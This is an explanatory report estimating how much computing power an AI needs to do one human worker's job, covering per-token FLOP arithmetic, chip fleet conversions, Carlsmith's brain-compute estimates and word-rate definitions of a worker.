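# How much computing power it takes to run an AI equal to one human worker

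## The quantity being estimated and its units

The runtime compute of a human-equivalent worker is the computing power an AI system uses while it does as much work as one person would in the same time. Forecasters use this number to estimate how many human workers a stock of computer chips is equivalent to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, points out that companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, much faster than the human population can double. If AI could fully substitute for human labour, the workforce could then grow many times faster than it does today, and the economy with it.

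Epoch AI estimated from press reports that around September 2025, OpenAI had the use of computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA. About 44% of that capacity, equal to some 480,000 H100s, was running models for users, and the rest went to training and experiments. How many people's work could 480,000 H100s do?

The estimate depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic, how much arithmetic a model needs for each piece of text, and how much text is equivalent to an hour of a person's work. Engineers can estimate the first two to within a factor of about ten. The third depends on people as much as on machines and is the hardest to estimate.

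### Operations, tokens and parameters

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed, as kilometres per hour does for distance. Chip makers confusingly write the speed as "FLOPS". An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

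Language models read and write text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. This is only approximate, since the same sentence can be split into different numbers of tokens by different models, and the ratio differs in other languages. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI hides those steps from the user but counts and bills them as output, so chips may have to process a great many tokens to produce a ten-word answer.

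A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that its developers set by training. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous step and adds the result to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, wrote the cost of a token as

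2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context length × width

and the first term is still the standard rule; *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same two FLOP per parameter.

Most large models now use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Much of the model is split into blocks called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used, called active parameters, count towards the computation per token. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, with 16 of 896 experts used per token. One token therefore takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. K3.1 Pro, announced on the Kimi blog in October 2026, is K3 with further training, so it is the same size. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. Epoch AI's researchers guess that GPT-5 has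 between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which gives 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Any headcount based on that guess has the same sixfold range.

The second term in the formula is the computation used to compare each new token with the text before it, called the context. This term grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their training estimates because their models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time. For a standard model with an internal width of 1,600 numbers, it would have added about 5%. For a standard model 7,168 numbers wide, it equals the parameter computation at about 86,000 tokens of context, and current models accept up to a million.

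*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, compares the larger model, V4-Pro, with the older V3.2. At a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. Two FLOP per active parameter is best read as a lower bound, accurate for short contexts and too low for long ones.

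The requirement for one worker counts only inference, which is the running of a finished model, because starting another copy doesn't require training the model again. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to adjust it, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, using roughly 10^25 FLOP before the later rounds of fine-tuning. Running the model takes about 10^11 FLOP per token, so the training run used as much computation as writing 99 trillion tokens would.

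### From chips to usable compute

Large fleets mix chips of several makes and generations, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. An 8-bit number is stored in eight binary digits, which makes it less precise but speeds up the arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

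The speed to use for H100-equivalents is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second). This is the H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the same figure. NVIDIA's product page lists 3,958 teraFLOPS at 8 bits. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, and the speed without it is half. The product page also lists 1,979 teraFLOPS, but as the 16-bit speed with sparsity.

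That figure is a peak, and chips running language models fall well short of it, mostly because data reach the arithmetic units too slowly. Utilisation is the share of the peak used for useful work. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference, based partly on its estimates for the openly available models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The 480,000 chips in the OpenAI case have a peak 8-bit speed of 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP over a day. Epoch AI estimates that around 10^25 of that, roughly an eighth, is useful. Dividing the useful amount by a guess at the FLOP needed per GPT-5 token gives a capacity of roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

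We can check this against usage figures, which do not involve chips. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, assumed 4,000 tokens for each, and added a quarter for the software developers who use the model directly. That makes 20 trillion tokens a day, towards the low end of the range. The agreement is only rough because the message length is an assumption, but Google reported a similar volume for its own models in July 2025, at 980 trillion tokens in a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

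Chip counts also go out of date quickly. In a later model based on OpenAI's disclosed electrical power, Epoch AI estimates that the company had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) a year later. Even if the compute per worker had stayed the same, the number of workers OpenAI could run would have grown about 4.5-fold.

### Two identities and a small example

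Two lines of arithmetic connect these quantities. One gives the requirement for a single worker:

**required FLOP/s per worker = tokens per second × FLOP per token**

where FLOP per token is about 2 × active parameters. The other turns a fleet into a headcount:

**number of workers = usable compute ÷ compute per worker**

where usable compute is the number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation.

Suppose a company runs Kimi K3 on 1,000 H100s at 10% utilisation, and that one worker is equivalent to 10 tokens per second, a figure chosen only because it is round.

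- Each token costs 2 × 104 billion, or 2.08 × 10^11 FLOP.
- At 10 tokens per second, a worker requires 2.08 × 10^12 FLOP/s.
- The chips deliver 1,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.1, or about 1.98 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The company can run about 95,000 workers at once.

Each input multiplies or divides the estimate, so an error in any input changes the result by the same factor. The estimate is 48,000 at 5% utilisation and 285,000 at 30%. If a worker is equivalent to 100 tokens per second instead of 10, the original estimate of 95,000 falls to 9,500.

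Each of these workers takes up about 1% of an H100, but that figure only makes sense for a fleet of chips that serves many streams of text at the same time. At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips.

### What "one worker" can mean

The headcount also depends on what the company is counting.

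For economic questions, output is the natural thing to count. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output equal to what one person produces in the same working time, whether it comes from one copy of the model or thirty. The comparison holds only for tasks that the AI can do. Epoch AI's researchers warn against reading such a headcount as the number of jobs about to disappear, since people can do many tasks that current models cannot, however much compute the models get.

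People also count agent sessions. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and a session is one agent running continuously. Sessions are an inconsistent unit because their speed depends on how the operator sets up the servers. NVIDIA reports more than 150 tokens per second, or over 110 words, for each user of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its GB200 NVL72 system. Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast as the ordinary one. If the sessions in the example ran at 150 tokens per second, the thousand chips would hold about 6,300 of them instead of 95,000, but the total amount of text would, in theory, be the same.

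"One worker" can also mean one mind running at human speed, a system that does as much computation per second as a human brain. If that takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the usual brain-based figure, the same thousand chips hold about 200 minds. The same small data centre can therefore hold 95,000, 6,300 or 200 workers depending on the definition, so a headcount is close to useless unless the definition is given.

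Working hours can also cause confusion. A full-time job takes up about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that matches a person hour for hour and never stops works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time workers. The ratio is 24 ÷ 8 = 3 on a working day, and weekends raise it to 4.2. The example's figure of 95,000 is the number of workers active at any given moment, which is equivalent to about 400,000 full-time staff.

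This conversion is easy to apply twice by accident. Epoch AI's researchers divide the tokens that a company's chips produce in 24 hours by the tokens that match one person's eight-hour day. Their method already includes a factor of three for the chips' longer day, so multiplying the result by 4.2 would count the extra hours twice.

The 4.2 is also purely a count of hours. If a reviewer has to throw away half of what the agent produces, the figure drops to 2.1, and subtracting the reviewer's own time lowers it further. If the agent cannot do the job, running it for more hours adds nothing. Some work also stops overnight, however capable the agent is, because the next step depends on somebody who is asleep.

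### Three approaches to the missing number

The figures for chips, utilisation and model size come from engineering, but the compute per worker has to be estimated in other ways. Researchers have tried three methods. In the brain-based estimate, they work out how much computation would match a human brain and take that as the requirement. In the thinking-rate estimate, they express a person's reading, speaking or inner speech in tokens per second and multiply by the compute needed per token. In the task-based estimate, they give an AI a task that takes people a known amount of time and measure how many tokens it uses or how much it costs to run.

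The brain-based method gives an estimate in FLOP/s without reference to any particular model. A token count from either of the other two methods can be converted to FLOP/s only for a specific model. For example, running at 10 tokens per second takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on Kimi K3 and half that on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

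## The brain-based estimate: about 10^15 FLOP/s

The human brain is the only system we know of that can do every job people do, including accountancy, surgery and plumbing. If we knew how many FLOP/s it takes to match the brain, we would have a requirement that covers all of these jobs, even those that no current model can do.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) was written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts. He tried four methods of estimation and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain.

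A brain-based figure is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough, and the true minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have ever seen is a steel one. You can work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel, and you may end up confident that 100,000 are enough, but you still don't know whether a cleverer design would need only 5,000.

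### Counting spikes

The brain contains about 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another in brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, and at each synapse it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight. Artificial neural networks loosely copy this arrangement, with parameters in place of synaptic weights.

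Carlsmith puts most trust in what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model these signals well enough that the model could do whatever the brain does. Nothing inside a cell can affect behaviour unless it changes the signals that the cell sends out, so the model can skip most of the cell's chemistry. The core of the method is a multiplication:

**synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s**

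- A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.
- The average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- Each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model.
- The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Counting in powers of ten, the middle of that range is 10^15.

The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which took 100 spikes a second as the average. Neurons can fire even faster than that, but spikes use too much energy for the average to be so high. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated that they average 0.16. Recordings probably make the brain look more active than it is, because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest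 cells. If the average were 10 spikes a second, which Carlsmith doubts, the top of the range would rise to 10^18.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that the computer handles each spike with a single addition, adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. His figure can therefore be compared directly with the 8-bit speeds that analysts use for H100-equivalents.

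In a real neuron, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds instead of happening all at once. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers it and leaves room for anything else the simple model misses.

The model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this looks negligible at first. But a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas a simulation may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The cost depends on how much detail the neuron model includes:

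| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many known firing patterns (13 FLOP per millisecond) | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane (120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond) | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

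Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than is needed to model firing decisions, and his impression is that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view, perhaps a majority, would agree. He therefore uses it as his upper end, and his range for firing decisions is the same as for synapses, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

People learn new tasks at work, so an estimate covering everything the brain can do has to include the computation for changing synapses with experience. Nobody knows which learning rule the brain follows. The simplest candidates, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, would roughly double the compute needed to run the network, according to the experts Carlsmith asked, or triple it by the rule of six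 FLOP per parameter. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse keeps several records that fade at different speeds, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30.

Slower changes, such as the growth of new connections, add little to the total. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appear or disappear over two weeks, so the total would barely rise even if each change took a great deal of computation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which gives a third range with the same upper end. Three ranges of 10^13 to 10^17 add up to 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he leaves the total at 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are too imprecise for a factor of three to matter.

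The matching ranges don't independently confirm one another. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike, saw that a hundredfold margin would cover most of the complications he knew of, and rounded heavily. The method also counts computation at synapses only when spikes arrive. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, before allowing for complications.

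### Comparing parts of the brain with machines

Another approach, the functional method, is to find a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, see how much computation the machine uses, and scale that up to the whole brain. This doesn't require knowing what goes on inside neurons.

The retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, is a natural place to start. It does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results onward along about a million nerve fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated its work as detecting edges and motion. From his experience with robot vision, he reckoned that one detection takes about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections a second for each fibre:

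1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is somewhere between a thousand and a million times as big as the retina, depending on whether you compare neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. Multiplying the retina's calculations per second by that ratio gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Moravec himself scaled by mass and volume and settled on 10^14.

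The retina does more than Moravec accounted for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes the retina sends out. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to model a whole retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

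He gives these high figures little weight. The researchers hadn't tried to find the smallest network that would work, and it is unclear how the computation needed grows from a few cells to a million. One of the networks would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can identify the objects in ten colour images a second, each about 20 times that size, with half as much computation. A small patch of retina seems unlikely to do more work than the classifier.

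Another estimate compares the brain with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The brain does the same work in the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. This region has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, but it also handles movement, prediction and much else.

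In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that image classification uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. He also assumes that a classifier as robust as human vision would need 10^12 FLOP/s, 100 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by that share of the brain's capacity gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

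He admits that these inputs are "very made-up", and the question of what fraction of the visual cortex's work the classifier does may have no answer. He suggests it is like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A million-fold error would therefore be hard to rule out. Still, this method gives an estimate far above 10^17 FLOP/s only if you assume that the classifier does a tiny part of what the visual cortex does, which is weak evidence that the spike-counting range isn't much too low.

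### Limits from energy and communication

Physics may set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Under Landauer's principle, a computer must give off at least k × T × ln 2 of energy each time it erases a bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

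An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits. A perfect computer running on the brain's power could do no more than about 10^21 of these operations a second. Current designs for multiplication circuits erase about 500 bits per operation, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19.

This would be a firm ceiling if the brain worked like an ordinary chip. But in theory a computer can do long calculations while erasing very little, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. A brain that did this could do more useful computation than the limit suggests.

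The better argument is that brain tissue looks nothing like a reversible computer, which must waste almost no energy. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum. One molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, releases about 36 times the minimum. The computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain must use at least ten of these molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument more convincing than Landauer's principle itself, and thinks it very unlikely that the requirement exceeds 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

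His last method, which he discusses only briefly, starts from how fast the brain can move information. A computer that calculates faster than it can move data leaves some of its processing power unused, so a well-designed system should roughly balance the two. Christiano estimates that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across longer distances. NVIDIA's V100, an older AI chip than the H100, moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the brain moves less information than a V100, perhaps it also does no more computation, which would mean 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

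The comparison changes once we include memory. At about one byte per synapse, the brain has as much memory as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together can do thousands of times as much arithmetic as one V100. AI Impacts, a research group, made a different comparison, using a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. It treated each spike through a synapse as following one link, and found that top supercomputers do about 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they follow. Applied to the brain, that ratio gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked neither calculation closely, and the method's results vary too widely, from 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, to narrow the estimate much.

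### "Given the right software"

| Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes, firing decisions and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, using Moravec's robot vision | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, using networks that predict spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, using an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | at most 10^14 |
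| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain at tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own judgments. He notes that neuroscientists have no consensus on the subject, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

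Both probabilities come with a big condition, "given the right software". In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and did 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them had the raw speed for about $100,000, but nobody could make them do an office job. Somebody has to create a program that uses the arithmetic as well as a brain would, and training that program takes far more computation than running it. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy.

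A headcount of AI workers based on 10^15 FLOP/s each therefore counts copies of a hypothetical program. A real AI system might be less efficient than the brain and need more, or it might need much less. Kimi K3 writes ten tokens a second using about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but we can't determine from facts about neurons whether writing at that speed amounts to the work of one person.

### Higher and lower figures

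Most earlier estimates also counted synapses and multiplied by a firing rate. Carlsmith surveyed them and found results from about 10^12 to 10^17, in assorted units. He attributes the spread mainly to different guesses about the number of synapses and how often they receive spikes. Because these estimates share a method, their agreement is only weak evidence that the method works.

The larger figures usually come from people who wanted to simulate the brain in more detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy a brain into a computer at different levels of detail. Their lowest estimate, for a coarse model of the brain's networks, was 10^15 FLOP/s. They estimated 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cells' metabolism, and 10^43 for one that follows single molecules.

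In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus fell between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The people who attend such workshops are an unusual group, though, and copying a brain is more demanding than doing its work, which doesn't require reproducing its metabolism. Part of the difference from the 10^15 estimate also arises because Sandberg and Bostrom counted operations at every time-step, whether or not a spike arrived, which adds a factor of a thousand or more.

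In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that simulating a personality would take at most 10^19 calculations a second. He multiplied 10^16 synaptic events a second by 1,000 calculations per event, to cover complicated interactions among a neuron's inputs. His estimates from particular brain regions were much lower, at 10^14 to 10^15.

The estimate could also be as low as about 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a high-end gaming graphics card. If the brain has 10^14 synapses and each receives about one spike a second, then one FLOP per spike gives 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating every spike may also be wasteful. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain seems to use large groups of them to represent a single quantity. One study found that about ten variables could describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A programmer who understood what the network was for could compute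 those ten variables without simulating the neurons.

Nobody has that understanding yet, and without it the lower figure is hard to reach on real chips. AI chips get their speed by multiplying large blocks of numbers, zeros included. Suppose that only one in ten of the possible connections in a patch of cortex exists. Blocks with room for every possible connection would then have 10^15 entries for 10^14 synapses, and processing them all 100 times a second would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. On this reckoning, 99.9% of the arithmetic is wasted. The same brain can therefore be fairly described as performing 10^14 FLOP/s, counting only useful operations, or 10^17 FLOP/s, counting everything a chip would have to do if it copied the wiring directly.

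### Could neurons be more complicated than this?

People who think 10^15 is far too low usually argue that a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. The best evidence for this comes from dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its signals. Inputs on the same branch can amplify or cancel one another before they reach the cell body, and branches can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

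To estimate how complex a neuron is, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying that by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the usual figure of 10^15. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the complexity seems to come from a specific feature of real neurons.

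Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't adopt the number. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network could probably do the same job, and they were trying to predict every spike to the millisecond, which the brain may not need. Something can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. The study proposed a good test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith says that if this worked, it would be very strong evidence that the simple models are wrong.

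Dario Amodei, who was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now runs Anthropic, suggested why dendrites shouldn't add much to the estimate. They branch like a tree, so a neuron can't have more branching points than inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are split among ten branches, each of which does its own small calculation before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total goes up by a factor of about 11 at most.

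The argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the model adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation only for spikes, and a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond. If the model also had to update 100 branches every millisecond, the computation required could rise a hundredfold. Several experts thought that a handful of branches would be enough, or that the model could update them less often. Carlsmith says dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions take. That seems right to me given his evidence, since a hundredfold increase is easy to imagine, but only one study supports a millionfold increase.

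Another worry is that chemical signals could add to the computation required. Besides the fast transmitters that work at synapses, neurons release substances that drift through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells behave. These substances clearly matter to how people perform, since fear and alertness depend on them. Carlsmith argues that they could still take little computing power to model, because they spread slowly, their effects can last from a fraction of a second to minutes, and one signal goes to many cells at once. A cell may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet, so there is much less to compute than at the synapses.

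He makes a similar argument about glia, the brain's other cells, some of which also seem to process information. There are about as many glia as neurons, so if each needed as much computing power as a neuron, they would only double the total. By one estimate, each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The neuroscientist Eve Marder cautions that slow and fast processes in the brain affect one another. If a model had to update all the slow variables as often as the fast ones, the slow ones would no longer take so little computing power.

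The most general objection is that we don't know which biological details we can leave out. Each neuron contains many kinds of ion channel and an enormous number of interacting proteins. Henry Markram, who led a large brain-simulation project, has estimated that simulating the brain at the molecular level in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing power, much as counting transistors overestimates a chip's, though by a smaller factor. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which switch up to 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per switch and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually does 10^14 FLOP/s, so that estimate is 200,000 times too high.

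Evidence from simple animals is mixed. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce a steady rhythm that drives its muscles, and fairly simple models reproduce the rhythm well, even with very different settings for the individual cells. The models are worse at reproducing smooth changes from one rhythm to another. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers couldn't measure enough of what the cells were doing, and this seems to have been a bigger obstacle than computing power. The same problem is why nobody can yet show that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a human brain.

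### From a brain to a workforce

This uncertainty leads to very different estimates of how many workers today's chips could run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips for serving users did about 10^25 useful FLOP a day in late 2025, or 1.2 × 10^20 per second. If each brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough to run about 120,000 brains at once. At 10^13 FLOP/s it is enough for 12 million, and at 10^17 it is enough for 1,200. At 10^21, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely but doesn't rule out, all those chips together would run about an eighth of one brain.

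Forecasters have used the figure anyway. Carlsmith chose to work in FLOP/s largely because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed an estimate in that unit for her "biological anchors" forecast of when training human-level AI would become affordable. Cotra used 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and 10^16 for the AI system, because she assumed engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's.

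Economic models use the requirement more directly. In Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, the computation needed to run an AI helps determine how much work a given stock of chips can do. Epoch AI's GATE model lets the requirement vary by task instead of assuming that every task takes as much computation as a whole brain.

In "We Won't Be Missed", the economist Pascual Restrepo argues that if computers could do all economically valuable work, a person's pay would come to depend on the cost of the computation that could replace them. At a fixed price for computation, a worker who took 10^17 FLOP/s to replace would then earn a hundred times as much as one who took 10^15.

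## The thinking-rate estimate: a worker as a stream of words

Language models do all their work by reading and writing text. If we can also describe a person's work as a stream of words, we can compare the two directly, without considering neurons.

Office workers produce many words in emails, reports and meetings, and many people also talk to themselves silently while they think. Forecasters disagree about which of these words to count, and their proposed rates range from about 1 to 13 tokens per second.

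### The proposed rates

People type an average of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), or 52 by other measurements, which is about 1.2 tokens per second. A few typists reach 120 words a minute, but the neuroscientist Markus Meister and his student Jieyu Zheng calculated that even they convey only about 10 bits of information a second. Champion video-game players convey information at the same rate, because they move their fingers faster but have fewer keys to choose from.

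Typing speed doesn't count the thinking a person does between sentences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, tried to include it in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a forecast of rapid AI progress. He put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute, or about 1.7 per second. At that rate, a 40-hour week of thinking comes to 240,000 tokens.

People speak and read faster than that. Steinhardt (2023), in *What Will GPT-2030 Look Like?*, gives 160 words a minute for ordinary speech, or 3.6 tokens per second. One estimate of average reading speed is 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens per second. Reading speed matters here because a model uses about as many FLOP per token to read text as to write it.

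Epoch AI argues that counting only the words people speak or write would probably give too low an estimate, since people think far more than they speak or write. It assumes people think at 380 words a minute, which is 8.4 tokens per second, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI's worker produces about as many tokens in a day as Aschenbrenner's does in a week.

The highest of these rates is Tom Davidson's 10 words (13.3 tokens) per second, which he meant as a generous allowance for all of a person's writing, speaking and thinking. It is generous, since typing, reading and thinking all at once, at the speeds above, would total only about 11 words per second. Davidson also gives the rate as 10 *tokens* per second, which is a quarter lower. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, also assumes 10 words per second for a person, since it equates 500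 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed.

The last column of this table gives the compute needed to match each rate on Kimi K3, at 2.08 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

| What the rate counts | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Tokens in eight hours | FLOP/s on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 33,000 | 2.4 × 10^11 |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 75 | 1.7 | 48,000 | 3.5 × 10^11 |
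| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 100,000 | 7.4 × 10^11 |
| Reading | 238 | 5.3 | 150,000 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Thinking | 380 | 8.4 | 240,000 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| Writing, speaking and thinking together (Davidson) | 600 | 13.3 | 380,000 | 2.8 × 10^12 |

### Where the 380 comes from

Epoch AI probably took its thinking speed from Steinhardt, who uses the same figure. Steinhardt wanted to know whether language models already produced words faster than people think them. In April 2023 he measured GPT-4 at about 370 words a minute, almost exactly the human thinking rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5 at about 1,200.

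Steinhardt's own source was a study of inner speech by the psychologist Korba, who found that people think in fragments more than in whole sentences. Somebody might think "keys, car" and mean "I left my keys in the car". Counting only the fragments, which Korba calls elliptic thought, gives 380 words a minute. Expanding each fragment into the full sentence it stands for gives about 4,200. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it is close to reading and listening speeds, which are mostly between 300 and 400 words a minute.

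That is a sensible reason to choose a round number, but it doesn't show that 380 words a minute is the right rate to compare with a model's output. Models mostly write in sentences, and Steinhardt doubts that they could match the brevity of elliptic thought. If a model has to spell out everything a person leaves unsaid, the better comparison may be 4,200 words a minute. A worker would then equal 93 tokens per second, or 2.7 million a day.

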